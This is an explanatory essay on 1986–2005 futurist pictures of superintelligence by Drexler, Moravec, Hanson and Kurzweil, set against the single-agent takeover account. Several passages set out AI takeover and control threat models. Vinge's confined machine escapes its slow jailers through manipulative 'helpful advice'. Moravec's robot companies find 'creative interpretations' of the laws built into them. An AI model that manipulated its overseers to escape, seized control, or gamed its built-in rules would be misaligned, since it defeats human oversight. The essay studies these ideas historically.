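# Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil and Hanson: rival futurist pictures of superintelligence

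## What the single-agent account claims

Superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds human beings at nearly all intellectual work. Between 1986 and 2005, four writers on technology described in some detail what a world with such minds would be like. Eric Drexler wrote about molecular machines and the software that would design them, Hans Moravec about robot companies, Robin Hanson about an economy of copied human brains, and Ray Kurzweil about people who join their minds to their computers. None of them put a single machine at the centre. In the same years, people they knew developed the idea that a single AI system with its own goals could outgrow everyone else and take control of the world. This single-agent account later became more influential than the others in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm.

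The account comes apart into four steps:

1. Some project builds an AI about as capable as a person, including at the work of building AI.
2. The AI improves itself, or designs better successors, faster than any rival project, firm or state can follow.
3. The AI has goals, and they differ from what people want.
4. It uses its lead to take control, and nobody can stop or correct it afterwards.

The conclusion depends on all of these. Others could probably deal with a machine that had strange goals if it had no lead over them, and a machine with an enormous lead might run the world well if its goals were kind.

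Runaway improvement is the oldest part of the single-agent account. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after.

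### The terms

Superintelligence can take several forms. Vinge called a human-level mind running much faster "weak superhumanity". By the strong kind he meant a mind of better quality, and he illustrated the difference with a dog, whose mind might not reach a single human insight even if it were sped up enough to live a thousand years. A research institute of a million tireless but unremarkable experts would also count as superintelligent if, as a whole, it far surpassed human science. This case matters to the single-agent account because such an institute would not need a single will.

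An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in ability caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. How explosive it is depends on how long each round takes. Suppose an AI needs twelve months to design a successor twice as able as itself. If every later generation also takes twelve months, ability grows 32-fold in five years, which is steep but ordinary exponential growth. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the design times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months. In theory, ability then passes every limit within two years. In an intermediate case, the first generation takes 12 months and later ones take a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on. Those times add up without bound, so ability never becomes infinite, but it doubles 82 times in the first five years, compared with five times under steady growth.

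*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats this time per generation as the neglected quantity. Growth can approach a vertical line on the chart only if the generation time falls rapidly to zero, and the paper concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. A successor that has to wait for new chips or a long experiment delays the whole loop.

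For the single-agent account, though, infinity matters less than what the curve does to a head start. Put two projects on the same curve, one of them three months behind. With steady yearly doubling the leader is always about 19 per cent more able, this year and in ten years. With halving design times, the leader has made an eightfold gain by month 21 and the follower a fourfold one. As month 24 approaches, the leader's ability grows without limit while the follower is only just coming up to eightfold. A small lead has become a total one. (The sum assumes that the follower cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has found, and a good deal of the later argument turns on that assumption.)

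Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is local if one project makes the transition alone. For example, a laboratory's system might match its own engineers in March and outclass every institution on Earth by May, while nobody else has anything like it. Takeoff is global if the whole economy makes the transition together, with thousands of firms buying slightly better systems each month and selling their own improvements to others. A similar distinction was in use by 2001 among a circle of technological optimists who called themselves Extropians. Reason magazine's report from their conference, *Live from Extro-5* (2001), describes a debate over "hard" and "soft" takeoff. In a hard takeoff, an independent, self-improving computer reaches superhuman intelligence in a very short time. In a soft takeoff, superhuman intelligence emerges from many systems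 that people have developed over the years to enhance themselves, and it becomes part of existing systems.

The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" combine two separate questions, how fast the change happens and whether it happens in one project or across the economy. One project might slowly pull ahead of the world over a decade, or a whole economy might transform in two years with no one in the lead.

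The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to put down any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and the republic could contain any number of people and groups who pursue their own ends. The four steps of the single-agent account therefore lead to one particular kind of singleton, and someone can expect a singleton without expecting a machine to rule it.

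Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He argued partly from history, in which bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, a trend that seems to point to a single order. This is weak evidence for a machine ruler, since every item in the series is a human institution. His other argument, which bears more directly on the single-agent account, was that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

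### Where the chain can break

Hanson disagrees from the start. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) supposes that designing intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. They may learn to copy a particular brain into a computer, one small unit at a time, before they understand much about how the whole brain works, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. In that case, the first minds to surpass ours would be uploaded people.

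An author can also accept human-level AI but deny that one project will leave the rest behind. Improvements leak, firms sell them, and engineers take what they know to new employers. The three-month head start in the example above is a much smaller advantage if the follower can buy the leader's version from last month.

The claim about goals has two weaknesses. Very able systems may need no large goals of their own if people build each one for a bounded job. Or the superior minds may be people who have extended themselves with machinery, as Kurzweil expects. Their goals would then start out as human goals, although nothing guarantees that they would stay that way.

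Vinge and Drexler already disagreed about control in 1993. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but thought that people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement hopeless. He compared a physically confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that also led to escape. He objected to built-in rules on economic grounds, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted competitors, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

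The locked-house objection assumes a single agent from the outset, since the slow jailers have no other fast minds to check their one prisoner's advice. The economic objection, by contrast, needs many competitors. It explains why somebody would build an unsafe machine, but not why any one machine should win.

### Four questions

Someone can reject the single-agent account and still expect a bad outcome. Hanson expected wages to fall steeply in an economy of copied brains, even without a rogue machine. So a fair comparison has to involve more than checking whether the chain of four steps holds.

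Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and improvements to the biological brain. Only the first fits the single-agent account comfortably. Hanson's copied brains are another route.

On the single-agent account, one actor holds power after the transition to superintelligence. A many-actor account, which some writers call multipolar, is any view in which power stays spread over many AIs, firms, people or states.

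The single-agent account requires a takeoff fast and local enough that nobody else can respond in time. Speed alone is not enough, because rivals may be speeding up too.

On the single-agent account, the danger is that the machine's goals override ours. Bostrom listed different dangers for a world in which many independent powers remain: arms races with new weapons; a race to colonise space, which Hanson had modelled in 1998, that burns up the resources everyone is racing for; evolution towards forms of life that nobody would have chosen; and one state or small elite getting a decisive technology first and turning it on the rest. A singleton might prevent all of these. But among separate states, a ruinous government loses ground to better-run neighbours, its people can emigrate, and other countries may step in, and none of these checks would exist if a singleton went bad.

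### Four authors and their circle

Drexler, born in 1955, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, as an undergraduate, assisted the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who was designing space settlements. *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to his idea of nanotechnology. Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he plotted the growth of computing power against an estimate of the brain's. According to Blair's summary in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he concluded that machines would be our intellectual equals or better by 2040.

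Hanson had done AI research for nine years when he wrote the 1994 paper, and he later became an economist at George Mason University. Kurzweil was an inventor whose successes included a machine that reads print aloud. He came to superintelligence through the growth curves of computing, and published his best-known book on it, *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005.

They knew one another's work from early on. Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* in *Technology Review* in October 1986, the year the book came out. Vinge relied on Moravec for the trend in computer hardware. In his 1994 paper, Hanson cites Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) to work out how small a body could house a copied brain, and he thanks Moravec and Vinge for comments on drafts.

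Two organisations held the circle together. One was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. The historian W. Patrick McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin’*, names software entrepreneurs such as John Walker of Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus among its early backers, along with many ordinary programmers who had done well when their companies went public. The institute held its first major conference at Stanford University in October 1989. Its board included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who also supervised Drexler's doctoral work and had been Kurzweil's mentor at MIT.

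The other organisation was the Extropy Institute. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, using the word to mean the opposite of entropy, and founded the institute in 1992. Its mailing list, which began a year before the institute, mattered more. Hughes (2002), in the critical survey *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, credits the list and its offshoots with thousands of subscribers. Bostrom (2005), who was close to the scene, recalls Hanson in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* as one of the list's more thoughtful regulars and rates its best exchanges well ahead of anything in print. Hanson himself reports that his 1994 paper appeared in *Extropy* and that many of the discussions behind it took place on the list.

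Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil and Hanson all spoke at the Extropy Institute's conferences, though seldom in the same year. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994) was the keynote at the first, in Sunnyvale, California. According to the institute's *Conferences & Summits*, Drexler gave the keynote in 1997, and Hanson sat on a panel that year about the arrival of AI, titled "Continuity or Singularity?". Kurzweil gave the keynote in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who soon became the best-known advocate of the single-agent account, spoke that year on a panel about how to make superintelligence friendly.

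Most Extropians distrusted central power. Hughes reports that in a poll of the list in early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. One of the movement's founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that good order arises from free dealings without anyone in charge. This distrust may have led some Extropians to imagine futures full of competing actors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were on the same list.

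## Drexler's replicators and design machines, 1986–1992

Drexler's account starts with manufacturing and turns to minds later. *Engines of Creation* sorts technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to the silicon chip, moves atoms trillions at a time. Molecular technology would put each atom where the designer wants it. Drexler's evidence that this is possible is the living cell. A ribosome, the cell's protein factory, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and builds the matching protein. Biologists had already separated ribosomes into more than fifty molecules, then mixed the pieces in a test tube and got working ribosomes again. Drexler's engineered counterpart is the assembler, a programmable arm much smaller than a cell that bonds a few atoms at a time to whatever it is building.

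### Why a day's lead could be enough

An assembler can build almost anything, including another assembler. Drexler imagines a replicator (an assembler with its own computer and instructions) of about a billion atoms. Placing a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes. Because the copies also copy themselves, ten hours would yield over 68 billion new machines, compared with 36 if only the original did the copying. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw material long before then.

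Replicators multiply by ordinary exponential growth, without the acceleration that the more extreme versions of the intelligence explosion need. The growth is sudden because the doubling time is short. If doubling takes 1,000 seconds, the replicators double 86 times in a day, and the leader can turn all the material and energy within reach into machinery before a rival one day behind has properly started. Drexler writes that countries used to be able to lag several years in technology and keep a rough military balance, but with swift replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

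All of this describes what happens once somebody has a working replicator. Drexler says much less about how long it might take to build one, or about whether several countries would develop crude early versions at the same time.

### Machines that design

Replicators build only what somebody has designed, so design becomes the slow step, and Drexler expected AI to speed it up. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world and works out how to build things, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Complete success in social AI would mean passing Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. Drexler thought automated engineering would matter more to the technology race and might well be easier, since an engineering machine needs knowledge and intelligence but does not have to imitate the human kind.

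Drexler's split between technical and social ability matters for control. The prisoner in Vinge's locked house escapes by giving its jailers advice, which takes social skill. A machine could be superhuman at designing engines and hopeless at persuading people, though nothing in Drexler's argument guarantees that it would stay that way.

Drexler's best evidence for technical AI was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that worked by rules of thumb and could revise them as it ran. Lenat gave it the rulebook of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget and then fight them, together with a simulator for the battles. EURISKO ran all night, designing fleets, testing them against each other and learning from the results, and in the morning Lenat weeded out the bad ones. In 1981 he entered the American championship with a EURISKO fleet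 so odd that the other players laughed at it, and won every round. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat won again with a very different fleet designed with EURISKO.

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, so this was a partnership. The setting also helped a great deal, because a game has exact rules and a simulator can show within moments which of two fleets is better. Real engineering is rarely like that, so the example applies to molecular machines only to the extent that engineers can test them as quickly and cheaply as Lenat could test imaginary ships.

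Drexler had a second route to machine intelligence, neural simulation, in case nobody worked out how thinking works. Engineers would study how neurons respond, map their connections in a brain, and build electronic devices that behave and connect in the same way. As with Hanson's copied brains, they would not have to understand the resulting thoughts. Speed was a large part of the attraction for Drexler. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, while electronic signals travel at a good fraction of the speed of light, so an electronic brain might run a million times faster than a biological one.

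Drexler then imagines using such a machine for engineering design. Every ten seconds, it does as much design work as a human engineer does in a year. It sits in a coffee-mug-sized block of sapphire riddled with cooling channels. Cables supply 15 megawatts of power, and three tons of water a minute carry off the heat. Optical fibres connect it to other AI systems, to simulators, and to assemblers that build its designs for a final test.

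The figures are consistent. Eight hours a day for 365 days is about 10.5 million seconds, and a millionfold speed-up cuts that to 10.5 seconds. Fifteen megawatts divided by a million is 15 watts, a little less than a human brain uses. Running for ten seconds takes about 42 kilowatt-hours, which Drexler priced at roughly a dollar, while a year of the engineer's work costs tens of thousands of dollars. One block running for a year would do about three million years of engineering.

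The ten-second figure leaves out waiting time. If a prototype takes an hour to build and test, the machine could do 360 years of design work in that hour, so it would need other projects to work on. The block is also only what Vinge would call weakly superhuman, because it thinks like an engineer, but much faster.

### Three ways to lose

The danger that made Drexler famous requires no intelligence. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell could crowd out real ones and fill the world with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People in the field already called this the "gray goo problem". Drexler explains that such replicators might be neither gray nor gooey, but that the name emphasizes that something could win the evolutionary contest and still be less interesting than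 crabgrass. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace worries about runaway machine life back to the 1910s and credit *Engines* with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

Drexler thought accidental gray goo was fairly easy to prevent. Bacteria adapt well because they descend from ancestors that adapted, whereas an ordinary computer program usually stops working after a random change. Designers can build replicators without the capacity to evolve. He worried more about theft and deliberate abuse, because those involve intelligent opponents.

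Drexler argued that a state needs its people because most of them make, move or grow things, or raise the children who will. Assemblers could do that work, and AI systems could replace the engineers, the administrators and, in principle, the leaders. With robots for soldiers as well, a government could prosper without most of its people, and Drexler feared that a totalitarian one might discard them. He also thought resistance would fail. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but can't occupy it, so guerrillas and strikers still have some power against a nuclear state. The new machines could hold territory, even against "a nation of Gandhis".

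The remaining danger is that AI displaces us. Drexler argues that our machines are evolving faster than we are and seem likely to surpass us within a few decades. He has in mind whole populations of machines that improve under competition, while people lose ground as a slower species might. Of the dangers he describes, this sounds closest to the single-agent account, but it doesn't require any single system to form a plan.

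### Machines that check machines

His remedies start from ordinary engineering. Suppose three systems inspect a design and each misses one flaw in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one flaw in a million, but if they share a blind spot, the rate rises towards one in a hundred. So Drexler wanted diversity of design as well as redundancy. He says someone who wants a reliable link between two islands should do more than just add cables to a bridge. They should build a second bridge elsewhere to a different design, then add a tunnel, a ferry and some airports. In software, separate teams can write programs for the same job, and the computer uses the majority result.

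Drexler applied the same thinking to AI. He argued that AI systems should be able to control other AI systems, just as courts restrain other institutions and immune cells restrain germs. The analogy depends on a condition that he states himself, that each of these contests "pits similar systems against each other", so the attacker has no obvious advantage. Much of the later argument is about whether AI systems would stay that similar, and people who expect one AI to leave the others far behind think they would not.

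Drexler developed a fuller design for many programs working together with Mark Miller, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) call it the agoric approach, after the agora, the Greek marketplace. Pieces of software, from small routines to large expert systems, would buy and sell services. No piece could read or tamper with another's internals, and each would pay for the computing it used. Say an engineer wants to know whether a bracket will hold. The engineer's program pays a modelling program a fee that covers the charge for the processor and a royalty for the modelling program's author. Prices would direct computing power to where people value it most, without a central scheduler. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) work out the mechanics, with auctions for processor time and negotiated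 terms for storage.

They expected small programs to form groups resembling firms, which would be centrally directed but trade with each other in a market. Negotiating over every small calculation would use more resources than it saved.

Most of this is about efficiency, but *Markets and Computation* also has an argument about what intelligence is. The authors suggest that human society is the most intelligent system now known, since no individual could equal what even the computer industry does. A tester judges a person's intelligence by setting goals and seeing how many the person reaches, how quickly and at what cost. One can judge a society or a market in the same way, even though its members want different things and the whole typically has no goals of its own. Intelligence therefore doesn't have to come with individuality, consciousness or will. If that is right, a superintelligence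 could exist without the third step of the single-agent account, in which the AI has goals that conflict with ours. (Drexler's 2019 work on AI services returned to this idea.)

The argument shows that the combination is possible, but not that a market of very able programs would be safe, because the programs still have goals, some of which might be large. The protection is supposed to come from the market's foundations, because a computer system can make certain kinds of cheating impossible, while human law can only punish them afterwards. That works only until some trader is clever enough to find a hole. Miller and Drexler also make the more modest claim that software spread over many machines and owners is harder to steal, just as a railroad is harder to steal than a car.

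For assemblers, *Engines* proposes a more physical approach, using limited assemblers that would make only what their makers had programmed them to make and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could use them to get cheap houses, cars and toothbrushes, and would then have less reason to steal or reinvent the unrestricted kind.

Scientists would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory for them. It is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. The working space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a demolition charge and a thick diamond shell surround it. Any attempt to break in sets off the charge, which burns almost as hot as the surface of the Sun and destroys everything inside. The laboratory lets out information but no matter. The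 user sees what looks like a simulation of atoms on a screen, while the computer moves real atoms to match and uses them to correct the picture. This partly gives molecular engineers what Lenat had, a quick and reliable test of each design. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could build the good designs outside the laboratory.

Drexler regarded all of this as a way to gain time. He expected that someone hostile would eventually build replicators independently. His lasting answer was active shields, automated defences that would patrol like white blood cells and destroy dangerous replicators wherever they appeared. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would develop these shields in the sealed laboratories by inventing attackers and defenders in turn, much as EURISKO had set its fleets against each other.

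### The leading force

Drexler's picture includes markets, mutual checks and swarms of small machines. The machines are distributed, but the politics are much less so, because somebody has to build the shields before anyone else can build what the shields are meant to stop. Drexler uses the term "leading force" for whoever develops assemblers first.

Drexler wanted the democracies to keep their lead in nanotechnology and AI and use it to build shields, and he argued for this by ruling out the alternatives. If one country bans the research, another takes the lead, possibly a more repressive one. A worldwide ban would have no clear boundary, since biochemistry shades into nanotechnology and ordinary computing into AI, and no inspector could be sure of finding a hidden laboratory. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying states with nuclear weapons and then trusting the conqueror. A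 balance of power won't hold when falling a day behind can be fatal. Drexler thought joint development with the Soviet Union was more practical than it sounds, but even that could leave two equally strong sides, each tempted to strike first.

Drexler thought the leading force would probably gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". If the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, he expected that force to use its advantage to make sure no opponent caught up. His confidence in active shields depends on this. The shields would work like an immune system, which copes with germs, but nobody can say how they would cope with an enemy that has half a continent's industry. Once the leading force has stopped its rivals from catching up, the shields only have to handle what someone can assemble in secret. If automated engineers work a million times faster than people, a one-year monopoly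 also gives the defenders the equivalent of a million years of human design work.

That is almost a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Drexler's leading force is a group of democracies with open institutions, and he wanted it to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. But it's hard to see how the leading force could do this and also stop a rival from catching up. It would have to know what went on in the rival's laboratories, and Drexler says that even a verified arms agreement would require constant, intimate inspection.

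Drexler wrote that the world would have to cope with "a concentration of power greater than any in history", and his answer was to extend the checks and balances of liberal democracy. He argued that democratic governments can already kill their citizens and blast continents, and that people live with this because those governments are fairly tame. But the same book warns of states that no longer need people, and governments are surely tame partly because they depend on their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve. Drexler trusts institutions to restrain governments after that dependence has gone. He may be right, but past democracies, which depended on their citizens, are weak evidence for it.

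The Foresight Institute has worked on this problem ever since. In its *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a popular follow-up to *Engines*, Japan, Europe and the United States race for molecular manufacturing while their strategists play out the possible wars and are shaken by the results. The much later *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes a distributed shield. Many powers would each own a part, the parts would monitor one another, and if one went rogue, the rest would together have the force to stop it. If one side can deploy its shield early, however, the others have a reason to strike first, and the chapter concedes that it has no simple answer to this. It also acknowledges a great fear that "an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover".

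### From replicator to factory

*Engines* was written for general readers. Drexler supplied the engineering in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and expanded it into a book, *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanosystems* covers the physics (heat vibration, placement errors, radiation damage), then bearings, gears and computers made of sliding rods, and finally complete manufacturing systems and the paths that might lead to them. No chapter deals with AI or social dangers. Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley later argued publicly over whether chemistry allows such machines.

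The main change for the argument about power was from the free-floating replicator to the factory. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the design in *Nanosystems* weighs about a kilogram and turns a solution of small organic molecules into about a kilogram of product in an hour. It has ten stages, and at each stage larger machines join the parts that smaller ones have made. None of the machines can copy itself. The book still sketches a minimal self-contained assembler, with around 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, as a step toward the factory.

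A factory bolted to a desk and fed on prepared chemicals is unlikely to become gray goo, but this limitation hardly reduces the leading force's advantage. If the factory can make all its own parts, it can make a second factory in about an hour. Given enough feedstock and power, 24 doublings in a day would turn one kilogram of factory into nearly 17,000 tonnes, so a rival one day behind would have no hope of catching up.

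### Hanson's complaint

In *My Critique of Drexler*, Hanson (2013) calls *Nanosystems* Drexler's best book, thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong, and counts Drexler among his heroes. He objects to Drexler's work outside engineering, where Drexler "seems to toss together his own seat-of-the-pants social reasoning". Hanson was mainly criticizing *Radical Abundance*, which Drexler published that year, but he makes the same criticism of several earlier books.

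Drexler hoped that abundance would bring peace, since nations would have little reason to fight over resources once everybody had plenty. Hanson replied that most economists long ago gave up on the idea that people stop wanting more when they have "enough". He argued that those with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still feel poor next to their neighbours and would struggle to catch up.

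The more damaging objection concerns suddenness. Drexler argues with great care that advanced nanotechnology is possible, Hanson says, and offers no argument that it will arrive quickly, beyond the fact that it could do things quickly once it existed. Jet planes circle the world in a day or two, but the first country to have any industry at all could not take over the world. Between present technology and full nanotechnology lies a wide landscape of partial abilities, and Drexler writes as if a helicopter will lift the hikers over it. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines*, with no visible acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. (At a constant rate his figures give about 60 to 240 years.)

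Drexler had warned readers in 1986 that politics was "softer" ground than technology. A reader commenting on Hanson's post pointed out that the estimate assumes human minds will do the work. If machines did much of it, it would be reasonable to expect an acceleration, which is roughly what Drexler meant the block of sapphire to show. But the block is a product of assemblers, so it can't explain how the first assembler could arrive suddenly. For a sudden arrival, capable AI would have to come before advanced nanotechnology, on computers that people already know how to build. Otherwise several countries might acquire partial abilities at about the same time, none would gain the overwhelming advantage, and the shields would have to survive the open-ended arms race whose outcome Drexler said would be hard to predict.

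## Moravec's robot companies and mind children, 1988–1999

Moravec expected human-level AI to come from ordinary computers as they got faster, so his forecast didn't depend on assemblers. His own work on robots had gone slowly. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired interview, he told Platt that he had spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it arrived three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet, while chess programs were already on their way to grandmaster level.

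In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) attributes the mismatch to evolution. Our ancestors needed to see and move well to survive, and they had hundreds of millions of years to improve. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly, but they hadn't noticed because until recently they had no competition. Programs that proved theorems and played chess had therefore dealt with the easy part, which Moravec put at about a millionth of the whole problem. He thought the rest would come from robotics, as engineers added abilities in roughly the order animals acquired them.

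### Measuring the brain by the eye

To work out how fast a computer would have to be, Moravec used the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and people who build robots had written programs that do some of the same work. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), sets out the sum:

1. The retina divides the image into about a million small regions and checks each one about ten times a second for an edge or a movement. That makes 10 million detections a second.
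2. An efficient program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina. Multiplying gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounds up to 100 million.

Moravec's earlier estimate, in *Mind Children* (1988), was 10 million MIPS. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his later history of his own forecasts, he used the same figure for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000 because he compared numbers of neurons. The tenfold increase in the later estimate delays the date by only a little over three years if computing power doubles every year, and by under seven if it doubles every two years.

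In 1999, Moravec thought a typical personal computer was a million times less powerful than the brain, a gap of 20 doublings. The gap would close in 20 years if computing power doubled every year, as he reported for the 1990s, or in 40 years if it doubled every two years, as in earlier decades. He allowed 30 or 40 years for computers to catch up.

The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, objected that too little was known about the other parts to rely much on such a calculation. The calculation also covers only hardware. Moravec expected software to follow because he thought AI had made no progress for thirty years for lack of faster computers. Its researchers had about 1 MIPS in 1960, and a typical researcher's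 desktop computer still had about 1 MIPS in 1990. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the argument had made him think seriously about becoming "much more hopeful about AI timescales". But he questioned whether progress really depends on the median researcher's computer, and complained that Moravec hadn't tried to answer the obvious objections.

Moravec told Platt that in the 1970s he had wrongly expected machines to equal people by the mid-1980s. Around 1978, he recalculated and added twenty years. He collected a hundred data points on past computers and did the retina comparison only after that. He rated the resulting projection at least 50 per cent probable.

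### Four generations of robots

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec expected general-purpose "universal" robots to develop through four generations of about ten years each. In 1999 he raised the computing speeds he projected for each generation to fit his higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS (1994 version) | MIPS (1999 version) | Comparable animal | What it adds |
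|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Small mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Monkey | A working model of the world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 million | 100 million | Human | Reasoning |

(In the 1993 text of *The Age of Robots*, the fourth generation has only 3 million MIPS, less than a third of his estimate for the brain at that time. It was probably a slip, since each of the other generations is about thirty times as fast as the one before.)

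Moravec illustrates what each generation adds with a robot that makes beef Stroganoff. The first-generation robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, and keeps doing so until the owner moves the work elsewhere or gets new software. A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each has a number for how desirable it is. Whenever the elbow hits the cabinet, a "pain" program lowers the number for the right hand, so the robot gradually switches to the left. A third-generation robot rehearses the meal many times in a simulation of the kitchen, so the collisions happen in the simulation. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that can query the simulation. If someone mentions that the water is running in the bathtub, the robot works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

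A fourth-generation robot could also accept much broader instructions, such as Moravec's example "make a smarter robot". That could start an intelligence explosion, but Moravec imagines many companies taking part at once, using hardware that anyone can buy. Platt adds that one robot could pass a new skill to others as easily as people send a program over the internet. If so, improvements would spread quickly and it would be hard for any project to keep a lead. The takeoff is global, but still fast enough that Moravec expected robot scientists to have made most of the scientific discoveries known in 2050.

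### Retirement from birth

Moravec's economics starts from a problem with demand. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people move into services and entertainment. Much of the money spent on these services comes from people who work in the primary industries, and robots don't buy services. When robots replace the last farm and factory workers, money stops flowing back to everyone else, and in the extreme case the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

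The owners would still have an income, and everyone else might live by serving them, as townspeople once served a landed gentry. Moravec didn't think a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with this. In the early 1980s, James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested one remedy, which was to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec preferred to extend the American pension system. The government would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement" of the original-model human race.

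Moravec illustrated life after work with Kuwait and the other rich Gulf states, where oil money and foreign labour already provided what he expected from robots, and with comfortable, cautious Switzerland. He expected big cities and large countries to matter less, and people to form "tribes" around shared customs or interests. Tribes would have to compete for companies, because a tribe that taxed them too heavily would drive them away and lose its income.

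By about 2050, the companies would have no human staff. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec also removes the human investors, which leaves people with influence only as customers and voters. As voters, their main job would be to protect their pensions. He saw no reason to give robots the vote, and had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that robots, unlike human slaves, would not have to be forced, because engineers could build them to enjoy the role.

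### Company law as a motive

A company is already a limited kind of legal person. It can own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life, and a court can fine or dissolve it even if it has no people to imprison. Moravec wanted to go beyond punishment by building the law into the minds of robot companies.

That mind would have two parts. Very powerful reasoning and simulation programs would make the plans, while much simpler programs, descended from the pain and pleasure signals of the second-generation robot, would determine which outcomes the company finds desirable. People would write the law, perhaps all of company law, into the simpler programs, with weightings to settle conflicts. If a factory could save money by dumping waste in a river, a company today may compare the saving with the likely fine, but Moravec's company would find the illegal outcome undesirable in itself,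 however clever its planning had become.

Moravec expected companies of this kind to have no desire to cheat, but thought they might find "creative interpretations" of the laws and would therefore need a period of tuning. This is harder than he makes it sound, because the tuners would have to recognise a bad interpretation by a mind much better at law than they are before it had done much damage.

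Moravec also foresaw that an accident, an unintended interaction or human malice could produce a rogue company with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". A rogue superintelligence is the central threat in the single-agent account, but Moravec treated it as a problem for law enforcement. The law built into the companies would include "police" clauses that make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or, if necessary, by force. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make overly large companies split into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people.

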